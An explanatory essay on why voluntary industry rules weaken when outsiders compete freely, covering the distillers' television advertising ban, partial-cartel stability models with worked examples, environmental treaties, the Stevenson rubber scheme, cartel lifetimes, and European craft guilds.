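# How voluntary industry rules weaken when outsiders can compete freely

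## Voluntary rules, their members and the firms outside them

In industry self-regulation, firms set rules for themselves and apply them through their own association or by public promise. Firms have made such rules about advertising, product safety and pollution, and some developers of artificial intelligence have recently made them about testing their models. Most of these rules cost money to follow. Members, the firms that have accepted the rules, bear this cost. Outsiders sell to the same customers but have not accepted the rules, so they can carry on as before unless a law stops them. Many voluntary rules have weakened or collapsed because members bore a cost that outsiders avoided.

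### A distiller and a brewer

Under its trade association's rules, Seagram could not advertise its whiskey on television, but Anheuser-Busch, which sold beer to many of the same American adults, could advertise there. The distillers had kept their advertisements off radio since 1936 and off television since 1948 as a concession to people angry at the repeal of Prohibition, Thomas Hemphill wrote in Regulation (1998). Brewers and winemakers, whose products drew less disapproval, saw no need for a ban. In 1995 the beer industry spent $626 million on television advertising, while the distillers spent $227.6 million on advertising of every kind, according to figures from the distillers' association printed in the Los Angeles Times (1997).

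Between 1970 and 1995 spirits fell from 44 to 29 per cent of the American market for alcoholic drinks, while beer rose from 45 to 59 per cent. In March 1996 Seagram ran a whiskey commercial on cable during an equestrian event, despite the distillers' voluntary ban on television advertising, and by June it was running the same commercial on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas. Seagram complained in a statement, carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996) column, that the ban penalised spirits because beer and wine faced no restrictions. Another distiller soon followed Seagram onto television. On 7 November the policy board of the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States, whose eight members accounted for about 90 per cent of the spirits sold in the country, voted unanimously to drop the ban.

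The ban may not have caused the distillers' loss of market share. They had their best year in 1979, three decades after they gave up television, and the analysts whom Hemphill cited attributed the decline to healthier living, stricter attitudes to drunk driving and a general move away from strong drink. Whiskeys accounted for most of the lost volume, while vodka, rum and tequila gained ground under the same ban. But Seagram's executives only had to believe that they would sell more without the rule to have a reason to abandon it. In a 1995 memorandum they had collected evidence that television advertising had helped makers of cameras and nicotine patches win sales from competitors, and they could see brewers using it every night.

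### Who makes the rule and who enforces it

Self-regulation is easy to confuse with four other arrangements. They differ in who makes the rule, who enforces it and whether an outsider may lawfully sell.

| Arrangement | Who makes the rule | Who enforces it | May outsiders lawfully sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation: rules that firms set for themselves | The firms, through an association or by public promise | The association, or only the firm itself | Yes |
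| Guild: an association of the masters of one trade in a town | The masters, usually under a charter | Guild officers, with the town's authorities behind them | Usually not inside the guild's territory; yes beyond it |
| Occupational licence: a permit that the state requires for a kind of work | The legislature, often through a board of practitioners | The state, by fines or prosecution | No |
| Cartel: an agreement among competitors to raise price or restrict output | The competitors | The members, since courts will not uphold an illegal agreement | Yes |
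| Club: a group that shares an advantage and can withhold it from others | The members | The club, by expulsion or by withdrawing the advantage | Yes, but without the advantage |

An arrangement's name is a poor guide to its type. The Fashion Originators' Guild, which New York dressmakers founded in 1932, had no charter or territory despite its name, and anyone could lawfully make dresses in competition with it. Many arrangements also belong in more than one row. A trade association that lets complying firms use a trusted label is both regulating itself and running a club, and the label is a club benefit, meaning an advantage that only members receive. The European Commission noted in its 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors that firms lose the right to such a label if they stop meeting its standard. A cartel that covers only some of an industry's firms is called a partial cartel.

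Firms seldom adopt costly rules out of altruism. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, pointed out that an industry may avoid more expensive government rules by persuading legislators that it can police its own members. Every firm in the industry then benefits, including free riders, which gain from other firms' restraint without sharing the cost.

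### Kinds of outsider

Most firms outside a voluntary code never joined it. Evans and Kelly (1999) reviewed the American drinks trade for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. Their report, *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry*, found three associations, each with its own code. Members of the Beer Institute brewed more than 90 per cent of American beer, members of the Distilled Spirits Council produced over 85 per cent of the spirits sold, and members of the Wine Institute marketed over 75 per cent of the wine. Yet the outsiders who troubled the distillers were brewers, rather than the few distillers outside the council. High coverage within an industry can therefore mislead if customers will switch to another industry's products.

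Other outsiders are former members. Trade associations depend on dues, and a firm that dislikes the pressure to improve can quit, as Nash observed in *Industry Codes of Practice*. Some firms reportedly resigned from the American chemical makers' association after it began in 1996 to press members that lagged on its environmental code. A resignation does more harm than a refusal to join, because the association loses income and the rule no longer covers the firm's production. Seagram, by contrast, broke the advertising ban while still belonging to the council. Unlike a firm that has resigned, a member that breaks a rule is still answerable to the association, at least in principle.

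A new entrant may bring a product that the members did not foresee when they wrote the rule. Pitofsky (1998), in *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, a speech he gave as FTC chairman, described a voluntary electrical code that required steel conduit, the tubing for wires, in high-rise buildings. A newcomer offered plastic conduit, which it claimed was cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. The steel makers and their allies sent 230 people to the code-writing association's annual meeting to vote against plastic, and won by 394 votes to 390. Because local governments had copied the code into their safety laws, the vote made it much harder for the newcomer to sell its conduit.

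Producers in another jurisdiction are the hardest for voluntary rules to influence. An association of American textile makers launched an environmental code in 1992, partly to distinguish its members' cloth from cheap imports that foreign mills might have made under laxer conditions. Nash found that only about a third of the members took part, mostly those supplying clothing brands that had their own codes. The association had no authority over foreign mills and put its main effort into lobbying for import quotas and tariffs.

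### What the rule protects

The damage an outsider does depends on the rule's purpose. When members hold back output to keep a price up, outsiders offset the cut by the amount they add. If members withdraw 100 tonnes from the market and outsiders add 40, supply falls by only 60 tonnes. An outsider with large spare capacity can therefore make such a rule ineffective, while a tiny one hardly matters.

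An industry's shared reputation works differently, because the public often cannot tell one firm from another. A conspicuous accident at one firm can damage the reputation of all the others, whatever that firm's share of sales. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in March 1989, opinion turned against the whole oil industry, and the American Petroleum Institute launched an environmental code the following year. If buyers can tell firms apart, though, an outsider's bad conduct may help members stand out, as the textile makers hoped.

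Other rules protect third parties, people who are neither buyer nor seller. In an example from the European Commission, two of ten washing machine makers agree to stop selling their more polluting models. Customers who want a cheap machine buy one from the other eight, and pollution barely falls. Each sale of a polluting model adds to the harm, so pollution falls further as more makers join. But some harms are weakest-link harms, which a single careless supplier can cause however careful the others are. If one firm will sell a dangerous material to anyone who asks, the other firms' caution may add very little safety, even if they make nearly all the sales.

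### Why an association cannot close the market

An association's authority comes from the consent of its members. It can fine or expel a firm that agreed to its bylaws, but it can't penalize a firm that never agreed, and expulsion only creates another outsider. It can try to influence the customers and suppliers that outsiders depend on.

The members of the Fashion Originators' Guild, who sold 42 per cent of American dresses priced above $10.75 in 1935, wanted to stop other makers from copying their designs, which neither patent nor copyright protected. They could not stop the copyists directly, so they refused to sell anything to shops that stocked copies. According to Judge Learned Hand's opinion in the Second Circuit's *Fashion Originators Guild v. Federal Trade Com'n* (1940), paid shoppers inspected stores, a "Piracy Committee" ruled on which designs were original, and the guild recorded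 offending retailers on red cards. About 12,000 retailers signed up. Copying of dresses at around $16.75 fell by 75 per cent, according to Columbia Law School's *A Lost Story of Fashion Week*.

Competition law ended the boycott. Hand held that the copyists had "as lawful access" to the market as the guild itself, and that firms may not band together to shut out such rivals even if consumers would benefit. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941) upheld the order against the boycott and refused to hear evidence that the boycott was reasonable. Pitofsky thought associations could still publish standards, name the members that fall short, and in most cases refuse certification to a firm that can compete without it. He added that private collusion serving a state's policy is immune only where the state actively supervises it. The European position is similar.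 A sustainability standard should leave non-participants free to sell lawful products that do not meet it, and an agreement among competitors to press rivals directly to withdraw such products is itself a breach of the rules. The American authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* (2026). They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

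### Erosion and harm

Whether the weakening of a voluntary rule is regrettable depends on what the rule does. Buyers gain when an outsider erodes a price-fixing agreement by undercutting it, but third parties may get hurt when an outsider erodes a safety agreement by skipping a test that members have agreed to run. In the washing-machine example, the Commission noted that the eight makers who stay out limit both the good the agreement can do and the harm it can do to competition, for essentially the same reason.

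Many rules are hard to classify. The American Medical Association's code of ethics, for example, protected patients from quacks but also protected doctors from competition. It once barred almost all advertising by doctors, and a later version allowed some but forbade "self-laudatory" claims. Miller (1985) recalled in *The FTC and Voluntary Standards* that the FTC concluded all advertising is self-laudatory to some degree. The FTC's order against the association still allowed it to forbid deceptive advertisements.

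The egg industry is a harder case because its certification programme required more cage space for each hen, which is kinder to hens but also means that fewer fit in the same barn. A 2019 jury found no conspiracy to reduce supply, and an appeals court affirmed that verdict in 2021, according to a statement from the trade association United Egg Producers (2021). In a separate suit by Kraft, Kellogg and other food manufacturers, a jury found that producers had limited the number of hens by means that included cage space, Fortune (2023) reported. The producers denied the claims. A court filing published by the Justice Department quotes one of them, Cal-Maine Foods, arguing that the accused producers held only 15.5 per cent of the market, too little for their participation to make the programme an unreasonable restraint on trade. That argument depends on other producers being free to supply more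 eggs.

The distillers' ban shows that a rule can end without much immediate harm. After distillers voted in November 1996 to end it, ABC, CBS and Fox announced that they would still refuse liquor commercials, and most large cable channels did the same. Children had already been watching beer commercials while the ban was in force. Evans and Kelly reported that, by one unnamed alcohol company's own figures, people under the legal drinking age viewed its network advertisements several hundred million times over several months. President Clinton and campaigners against drunk driving wanted the ban back, and they may have been right about what would eventually follow, but the added exposure in the first months was probably small.

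Voluntary rules weaken in several ways, often at once. Members lose sales to outsiders, and some leave. Such departures can eventually bring down the scheme, according to *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*. Those who stay may dilute the rule. Before distillers scrapped their ban, they had discussed allowing television commercials at restricted hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*. Members may also stay but stop following the rule, which is easy when hardly anyone checks, as Nash found of most American trade associations until the late 1990s. Or they may ask the government to help bring outsiders in. In April 1997 the distillers asked President Clinton to convene brewers, winemakers and broadcasters to write a common advertising code, but the Beer Institute and the Wine Institute did not support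 the idea.

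## How outsiders profit from members' restraint

When some firms cut output to raise a price, every seller in the market gets the higher price, including those that cut nothing. Each member therefore has a reason to leave and sell more. But leaving also lowers the price the departing firm gets. The agreement's survival depends on whether the gain from selling more is larger than the loss from the lower price. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) shows how to compare the two for a partial cartel. The model is about prices, but the same comparison is useful for any costly rule whose benefits reach firms that don't follow it.

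### The partial-cartel model

Suppose an industry has n firms making the same product at the same cost, and k of them form a cartel that sets the price. Each of the other n − k firms treats the price as given. It keeps producing until one more unit would cost as much to make as it would sell for. Write S(p) for the amount that an outsider produces at price p, and D(p) for the total amount that customers want at that price. The cartel can then sell only what the outsiders leave over:

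D(p) − (n − k)S(p)

The members face residual demand, which is what customers still want to buy at each price after outsiders have sold their output. The members choose the price that maximizes their joint profit and share production equally. If they raise the price, they sell less, both because customers buy less and because outsiders produce more.

In this model, an outsider always earns more than a member. Both have the same costs and sell at the same price, so an outsider could match a member's profit by copying its output. But at that output, an extra unit still costs less to make than it sells for, so the outsider produces more and earns a higher profit. The economist George Stigler noticed the problem in 1950, in a passage on mergers quoted by d’Aspremont and colleagues. He wrote that firms do better outside a merger than inside it, so its promoter can expect "almost every encouragement,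 in fact, except participation" from each firm.

A cartel can last even when outsiders earn more than members, because a firm's departure lowers the price. A member thinking of leaving should therefore compare its current profit with what it would earn as an outsider once the cartel has one fewer firm and the price has dropped. Let M(k) be a member's profit in a cartel of k firms and O(k) an outsider's profit alongside that cartel. The cartel is internally stable, meaning no member would gain by leaving, if O(k − 1) ≤ M(k). It is externally stable, meaning no outsider would gain by joining, if M(k + 1) ≤ O(k).

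With a finite number of identical firms, some cartel always meets both conditions. The proof starts with a cartel of one firm, which does no worse than no cartel at all. If an outsider would gain by joining, it is added. A firm that gained by joining would lose by leaving again, so the larger cartel is internally stable. This step repeats until no outsider would gain by joining or no outsiders are left. The proof fails for an industry of countless tiny firms. None of them can move the price, so a member loses nothing by leaving and no cartel is stable.

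### Ten firms, four firms and three

The proof does not show how big the stable cartel is, so the same economists used an example to find its size. *On the Stability of Collusion* (d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz, 1986) solves the example in full. At price p, customers want n(1 − p) units, and making q units costs a firm q²/2. The last unit then costs q, so an outsider produces until q = p. Without a cartel, the n firms supply np units, which equals demand at a price of 0.5, and each firm earns 0.125.

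Now let a = k/n be the cartel's share of the firms. Residual demand is n − (2n − k)p, and dividing it by k gives each member's sales, q = [1 − (2 − a)p]/a. If the cartel raises the price slightly, each member gains the increase on the q units it still sells. It also loses sales at a rate of (2 − a)/a, and each lost unit would have brought in p − q. At the best price the gain and the loss are equal:

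q = (p − q)(2 − a)/a, which simplifies to q = (2 − a)p/2

Setting the two expressions for q equal to each other gives the price, and the profits follow:

- price = 2/(4 − a²)
- member's profit = 1/(2(4 − a²))
- outsider's profit = 2/(4 − a²)²

For an industry of ten firms, the formulas give these figures.

| Members | Price | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.1667 | – |
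| 9 | 0.627 | 0.1567 | 0.1965 |
| 8 | 0.595 | 0.1488 | 0.1772 |
| 7 | 0.570 | 0.1425 | 0.1623 |
| 6 | 0.549 | 0.1374 | 0.1509 |
| 5 | 0.533 | 0.1333 | 0.1422 |
| 4 | 0.521 | 0.1302 | 0.1356 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.1279 | 0.1308 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.1263 | 0.1275 |
| None | 0.500 | – | 0.1250 |

If all ten firms join, each earns 0.167, a third more than under competition. A firm that leaves can raise its output from 0.333 to 0.627, and because the price falls by only 6 per cent, its profit rises to 0.197. Profit for each of the nine remaining members falls to 0.157, and any one of them could earn 0.177 by leaving. Departures continue until three members remain. Each of those three stays because it earns 0.1279 inside and would earn 0.1275 outside.

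The stable cartel of three members raises the price to 0.512, barely above the competitive 0.500. The members cut their output by 0.196 units in total, but the seven outsiders raise theirs by 0.081, which offsets about 41 per cent of the cut. In an industry of a hundred firms, the stable cartel would still have three members, and the price would be 0.5001.

Voluntary restraint holds up much better in small industries. With four firms, one leaves the complete cartel because it earns slightly more outside, 0.169 instead of 0.167. The other three stay, and the price settles at 0.582, about halfway between competition and a complete cartel. With three firms, none leaves, because a departure would lower the price from 0.667 to 0.563 and the leaver would earn 0.158 instead of 0.167. Each firm is such a large part of the market that its departure would lower the price enough to reduce its own profit.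 Counting firms is therefore a sensible first step in judging whether a voluntary restraint can hold, including one among the few companies that build frontier AI models.

The number three is specific to this example. When d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz presented it at a conference, the game theorist Reinhard Selten asked why the number never changed with the size of the industry. D'Aspremont replied that there was no reason to expect it to stay the same in general. The model also leaves out club benefits, which would give members another reason to stay. A more serious weakness is that it assumes outsiders ignore their own effect on the price, which is reasonable for one firm in a hundred but not for one in four.

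Posada (2001), in *Leadership Cartels in Industries with Differentiated Products*, dropped this assumption. In one version of his model, the cartel commits to an output first, and the outsiders then choose theirs, knowing that they affect the price. The stable cartel has three members if the firms' products are very different, and includes between 40 and 60 per cent of the industry if the products are nearly identical. Members of small cartels can earn more than outsiders in this version, because moving first lets them take sales from the outsiders.

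### A milder rule and new entrants

Members can restrain themselves partially. Von Auer and Pham (2023), in *Imperfect Collusion On Surveilled Markets With Free Entry*, also let the cartel commit to its output first, but they let its members' coordination range from useless (0) to perfect (1). They measured output on a scale where perfect competition produces 1. With nine firms, no fines and perfect coordination, their formulas give a cartel of six, three outsiders and total output of 0.875. If coordination is only 0.44, all nine firms stay in the cartel and total output is 0.694.

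The milder agreement therefore restricts the market more. Its members also earn more, about 0.024 each before fixed costs, compared with 0.010 under the strict agreement. It may therefore be reasonable for an association to weaken its rule to keep firms from leaving, at least when the purpose is to limit a total. The results for very small industries barely change. With perfect coordination, a cartel of three holds together, and a fourth firm would gain nothing by joining.

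All of these calculations fix the number of firms in advance, but high prices attract newcomers. Von Auer and Pham calculated the effect of free entry, starting with nine firms, all in the cartel, a coordination level of 0.4 and a small fixed cost of being in business. Thirteen more firms entered. The cartel grew to seventeen members, with five firms outside, and output rose from 0.714 to 0.952. A member's profit after fixed costs fell from 0.021 to almost nothing. The cartel lost most of its effect even though its membership nearly doubled, which is a good reason not to judge an agreement by how many firms have signed it.

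### Threats, and whether anyone would carry them out

Each firm in the original model looks only one step ahead. A firm in the ten-member cartel sees that it can earn 0.197 by leaving but doesn't foresee that others will follow. If it did, it might stay, because the outsiders end up with 0.131, less than the 0.167 that every firm earned at the start. The economist Joseph Stiglitz raised a related objection in the conference discussion printed with d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz's chapter. He said that nothing in the model stops members from threatening a firm that leaves, and that such threats can be credible if firms deal with each other repeatedly.

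Suppose the ten firms agree to return permanently to full competition if one of them quits. A quitter then gains 0.030 in the first year and loses 0.042 every year after. This threat keeps every firm in as long as firms value next year's profit at least 42 per cent as much as this year's.

Secret cheating is harder to deter than open departure. *What Determines Cartel Success* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) describes the standard model, in which a firm that secretly charges slightly less than the agreed price takes the whole market until the others notice. For the agreement to hold among ten equal firms, each must value next year's profit at least 90 per cent as much as this year's. With two equal firms, the threshold is only 50 per cent.

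Carrying out such threats hurts the firms that make them. Once a firm has left the cartel of ten, the remaining nine can earn 0.157 each if they continue without it, but only 0.125 each if they do what they threatened. They would be tempted to drop the punishment and renegotiate, so a firm that expects this has little reason to fear the threat.

The economist Scott Barrett made this problem central to his work on environmental treaties, where no court can force a country to join or stay. A worked version of his model from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has ten identical countries that share a polluted resource. Each unit of pollution a country removes is worth 10 to every country, and the cost to the country removing it rises with the amount removed. A country acting alone removes 40 units. Countries that sign a treaty take account of the benefit to each other, so each removes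 40 units for every signatory, which comes to 120 units each with three signatories and 160 each with four.

When three countries sign, each signatory earns 4,600 and each outsider earns 6,200. A fourth country would earn 5,600 by signing, so it stays out, and the largest treaty that holds has three members. That treaty raises the ten countries' combined benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, whereas a treaty among all ten would raise it to 200,000. The countries therefore get about 12 per cent of the possible gain.

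This closely resembles the result for cartels, except that outsiders to a cartel partly offset its restraint by producing more, while outsiders to this treaty go on removing 40 units each whatever the signatories do. Participation still stops at three, so the temptation to leave the effort to others is enough to keep an agreement small, even if outsiders don't offset the members' efforts at all.

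Barrett also studied countries that deal with each other indefinitely, counting only punishments that the other countries would still want to carry out when the time came. Large treaties then become possible, but mostly for problems where cooperation adds little. In one of FAO's examples, rich countries pay poorer ones to conserve species. If cooperation among twenty donors would add only 0.02 to their combined benefit, a group of up to 71 could sustain it, but no more than three could if it would add 1,823. A treaty with many signatories may therefore require little beyond what countries would have done anyway. However, Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that three countries can be too many for some problems, while 200 is still a small number for others.

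Some treaties contain drastic threats. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes one in which any signatory may end the whole treaty with nine months' notice if the parties cannot agree on a remedy for a violation. Everyone would lose from that, including the country that gave notice. The threat gives signatories a strong reason to comply, provided they believe one of them would carry it out.

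### An outsider with lower costs

Real firms differ, and it matters a lot which of them stays out. Cheikbossian and Mahenc (2012), in *Cooperation in the Presence of an Advantaged Outsider*, modelled a group of identical firms facing one competitor with lower production costs. If ten firms each spend 0.2 to make a unit and the outsider spends nothing, their formulas give a price of 0.25 when everyone competes and 0.40 when the ten firms cooperate.

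The ten members cut their combined output from 0.5 to 0.2, and the outsider expands from 0.25 to 0.4, which replaces half of the cut. Each member's profit rises from 0.0025 to 0.0040, while the outsider's rises from 0.0625 to 0.16. The outsider receives 87 per cent of the total gain from the members' restraint.

Members might still accept this, since they are better off than before. But the cost gap also weakens their discipline. They keep each other in line by threatening to flood the market, and the wider the gap, the more they would lose by carrying out the threat. Cheikbossian and Mahenc found that a wider gap makes cooperation harder to sustain in a small enough group. In larger groups the gap has no such effect, although the group's size itself makes cooperation harder.

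They connect the result to several commodity markets. The usual explanation for the failure of the international cocoa and coffee agreements in the 1980s and 1990s is that the dominant producers, Ivory Coast and Brazil, did not support them. In the early 1990s, collusion among three Asian-based makers of lysine, an animal-feed additive, collapsed into a price war when the American company Archer Daniels Midland entered on a large scale with lower costs. Some of the economists whom Levenstein and Suslow review argue that a large, low-cost producer can also hold a cartel together from the inside, by cutting its own output in a slump and sparing the weaker members.

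### The Stevenson rubber scheme

Rubber was very cheap in 1922, and most of it came from British colonies. Their governments adopted a plan to limit exports until the price recovered. Officials assessed each estate's capacity and set a quota, the share of that capacity the estate could export at the lowest rate of duty. According to the Hokitika Guardian (1922), the first quota was 60 per cent and the target price was 15 pence a pound. A member of parliament quoted an estimate that planters' costs were about 10 pence a pound (Hansard, 1926).

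The Dutch, who governed what is now Indonesia, refused to take part. *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* records that British-owned estates there, which produced 25 to 30 per cent of the colony's output, still agreed to limit their exports if the law bound growers in Malaya and Ceylon. The other 70 to 75 per cent of output remained outside the scheme. The agreement was only partly voluntary, because the law bound growers in Malaya and Ceylon, who could not leave one at a time as the firms in the model do. The case is therefore a fairly clean test of what outsiders can do to an agreement whose main members cannot quit.

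For a while the scheme seemed to work very well. The London rubber price rose from 18 pence in January 1925 to 56 pence in June, dropped to about 42, and was back at 56 in December. In a sample of 54 international cartels that Levenstein and Suslow discuss, the rubber cartel of 1923 to 1928 had the highest mark-up, at 400 per cent, compared with an average of 45 per cent. Rising demand also contributed, because American drivers were switching to low-pressure tyres, which at that time needed about two pounds more rubber each.

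Growers outside the scheme got the high price too. Planting had almost stopped between 1920 and 1922, but it resumed after the price rose, especially in the Dutch East Indies. *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* reports that native growers there planted a very large amount from 1925 to 1927. A member of Parliament asked whether the scheme was letting the Dutch expand at British expense. Leopold Amery, the colonial secretary, accepted that stable prices "must obviously benefit all producers who are not subject to restriction", according to Hansard's *rubber output restriction*, but he saw no reason to think British interests would suffer in the long run.

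The government allowed exports at full standard production from February to December 1926. That spring it announced that it would restrict them again if the price averaged less than 21 pence, well above the original target of 15. From May 1927 it held exports at 60 per cent, the level at which the scheme had begun, until it abolished the scheme in November 1928. According to Time, the American price bottomed out at 14.2 cents a pound in the slump of 1922 and at 17.85 cents six years later, only about a quarter higher despite the restriction. The price later fell to 8 cents, when the Dutch East Indies rejected another attempt to curb output.

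It is hard to say how much of this the outsiders caused. Rubber trees take years to yield, so most of those planted between 1925 and 1927 cannot have supplied the market before the scheme ended, and they probably did more to cause the later glut. In the meantime, outsiders could tap their existing trees harder. The economist James Griffin, who compiled the sample of 54 cartels, listed rubber among four that technological change brought down. If he meant this cartel, outsiders were only part of the cause.

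Malaya also kept its place in the trade, with a share of world supply that stayed above 30 per cent until the late 1980s, except under Japanese occupation, according to *about rubber*, an online history of the Malayan industry. The scheme fits the theory best in that outsiders got the high price without limiting their exports, while members had to return to their tightest quota to defend a much lower price.

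### Why cartels end

Levenstein and Suslow reviewed nine statistical samples, ranging from 23 to 1,348 cartels, and other researchers' case studies of 50 cartels in 19 industries. Average lifetimes in the statistical samples ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. In the case studies, the median was 6 years and the mean was 14, because a few cartels lasted for generations, though many others collapsed within a year. Firms keep forming cartels. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) reports that the US Justice Department prosecuted more than 500 of them for price fixing between 1961 and 2013.

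Economists have mostly worried about members who cheat, but outsiders also played a large part in ending the cartels in the samples that Paul Eckbo, Griffin and Suslow compiled.

| Sample | Cartels | Ended by cheating or disagreement | Ended by entry or substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample | 23 | 44% | 26% |
| Eckbo, second sample | 29 | 59% | 41% |
| Griffin | 54 | 33% | 33% |
| Suslow | 71 | 24% | 16% |
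| Case studies | 50 | Cheating under 10%; failed bargaining about 25% | Just over a third (entry only) |

Wars, prosecutions and other outside shocks account for most of the rest, and Griffin sometimes gave more than one cause for the same cartel. In the case studies, entry is the leading cause and cheating a minor one. The larger samples give a different picture, partly because they count secret cheating together with open quarrels over quotas. Together, these two account for about a third in the case studies, much the same as entry. The evidence doesn't show that outsiders are the main reason cartels fail, but they do far more damage than the attention paid to cheating suggests. The danger from them also grows with time, because high prices keep attracting newcomers, while members sometimes get better at settling their quarrels.

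None of these samples is random. Some contain only cartels that prosecutors caught, and others only agreements that left good records. Still, three studies found that cartels lasted longer when their members controlled more of the market, which fits the model well.

In Richard Posner's study of American prosecutions, 52 per cent of cartels with ten or fewer firms lasted at least six years, compared with 64 per cent of larger ones. The model would predict the opposite. Larger cartels may have lasted longer because trade associations usually organised them. High prices may also have kept weak firms in business, so that long-lived cartels ended up with more members.

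### Cartels that lasted

The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown, and South Africa's cement cartel lasted forty. Both controlled distribution through a joint sales agency, a single office that sells every member's output. Members don't set their own prices under this arrangement, so they can't secretly undercut each other. Five other industries in the case studies also used joint sales agencies, and most of the seven were among the more successful.

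Practice also helped. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before they formed a cartel in 1894, which lasted eight years. They tried again in 1906 with a stronger association behind them, and that cartel lasted fifty years.

Good organisation stops members from cheating, but it doesn't by itself deal with firms that never joined. Cartels that lasted often had a way to deal with them too. Fiona Scott Morton studied 47 attempts to enter shipping routes controlled by cartels of merchant lines. The cartel either made room for the newcomer or started a price war, which typically lasted three months and halved the price to the ports the newcomer served. Small entrants without much money were the easiest to drive out.

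Other cartels got help from governments. Potash producers obtained export tariffs, and citric acid makers obtained protection against cheap imports. A group of legal Japanese export cartels that the state actively supported lasted ten years on average, longer than the cartels in any of the other statistical samples. American salt makers in the nineteenth century also had some help from state regulators, and they tried many legal and illegal ways to fix prices and limit output. But it was too easy for others to start making salt, and none of their agreements lasted more than about two years.

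## Guilds and production beyond their reach

Craft guilds had the legal protection that the American salt makers lacked. For 300 to 600 years from the thirteenth century, nobody in most European towns could lawfully practise a trade such as weaving without a licence from its guild. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) describes this as a bargain in which rulers kept out competitors in return for loans, tax collection and political support from guild masters. The history of guilds therefore shows how an industry's rules fare both when the law backs them and when competitors can work where the law doesn't reach.

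### What a guild controlled

Guilds decided who could enter a trade. A boy usually spent several years as a master's apprentice, with little or no pay. In many trades he then worked for wages as a journeyman before he could apply to become a master, and only masters could run a workshop. Some guilds capped the number of masters. In seventeenth-century Paris, a city of half a million people, the clockmakers' guild allowed no more than 72. Other guilds limited entry through fees. The Paris grocers of the sixteenth century charged a journeyman about nine years' wages. Most guilds excluded Jews and all women except masters' widows.

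Masters also had to obey rules about their work. Depending on the trade, the guild might limit each workshop's output, specify its materials and tools, inspect its goods and cap what members paid for labour and raw materials. Ogilvie thinks guilds held selling prices above the competitive level, whereas Epstein (1998) argued in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* that guilds seldom fixed prices and, when they did, usually set a maximum.

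The masters ran the guild themselves, but their authority came from a town or a ruler, usually through a charter. Public courts punished outsiders and sometimes their customers. In 1662 a count's court in Bohemia fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild. A guild was therefore self-governing but seldom voluntary. Someone who disliked its rules couldn't keep working in the town without joining, just as a doctor today can't practise without a licence.

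### Ways round the guild

A guild had authority only within a limited area, which in provincial England often ended at the town wall. Merchants could have goods made outside it. Under the putting-out system, a merchant delivered wool or yarn to country households, paid them by the piece to spin or weave it, and collected the cloth to sell.

Rural manufacturers saved money in other ways besides avoiding the guild. In the mid-seventeenth century, Milan's woollen producers complained that their rural competitors paid less tax on oil and wool, owed nothing to the city's merchant guild, had lower rents, could choose the best spinners and didn't have to hire expensive city weavers. Epstein pointed out that only the last of these advantages had anything to do with craft guilds, and that Milanese firms had no trouble hiring cheaper country weavers themselves.

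A craftsman who wanted to stay near his customers could set up in a suburb or in an enclave, a pocket of land exempt from the guild. By 1600 even London's powerful guilds were struggling to control producers there. In Normandy in 1782, guild-free enclaves contained 85 per cent of cotton manufacturing and all of the woollen, paper and glass industries. Only 32 per cent of Vienna's 10,000 or so master artisans belonged to a guild in 1736. Some of the others worked legally, because town councils often let masters work without joining.

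Many people worked illegally, including journeymen who had never become masters and women whom the guilds would not train. Inspectors missed most of them. The London coopers' guild visited no more than 30 workplaces every three months in the seventeenth century, when the city had almost half a million people. Epstein concluded that the powers of guilds were often illusory. But Ogilvie points out that working illegally was costly. In 1706 unlicensed wigmakers in Paris were bribing guild officials with sums worth one or two years of a journeyman's wages, which suggests that they still feared punishment.

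Finally, goods could come from towns and countries without restrictive guilds. Ribbon makers in Basel and the Netherlands used a frame that wove several ribbons at once, which guilds elsewhere had forbidden. Most European governments banned the cheap ribbons made on it. Without such a ban, foreign makers would have been in the same position as outsiders in the partial-cartel model.

### York and the West Riding

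In 1334 York was the second-wealthiest English town outside London. By the 1520s it ranked fifteenth by tax paid, according to the Victoria County History's *Tudor York* (1961). Its weaving industry had collapsed. The mayor reported in 1561 that the city had no more than ten weavers, who now lived by making linen, and four woollen looms, which were mostly idle.

The mayor explained that clothmaking had moved to Halifax, Leeds and Wakefield, in the West Riding of Yorkshire. In his letter, reprinted in the Yorkshire Almanac's *A York official explains why textile manufacturing has left his city*, he cited nearby water mills and cheap rye and fuel for poor spinners and carders, who could also keep their own cows. He gave no wage figures, but people with such low living costs could presumably accept less pay than workers in York.

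Cloth output in the Leeds and Wakefield district rose from about 460 broadcloths in 1469 to about 6,240 later in the sixteenth century, according to Kirklees Cousins' *Expansion of the Wool Trade*. England as a whole made perhaps six times as much cloth in 1540 as in 1300, according to a history of the trade on Brewminate, and nearly all production except some of the finest cloth and some finishing had left the larger towns.

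Free rural weavers probably did not destroy York's guild industry on their own. York's output had already fallen a long way by the third quarter of the fifteenth century, when Leeds and Wakefield were still making very little. These two towns can't have taken all the trade that York had lost by then, although tax records from the period are unreliable and these figures leave out Halifax. Rural producers probably captured most of the later growth and made it very hard for York to recover.

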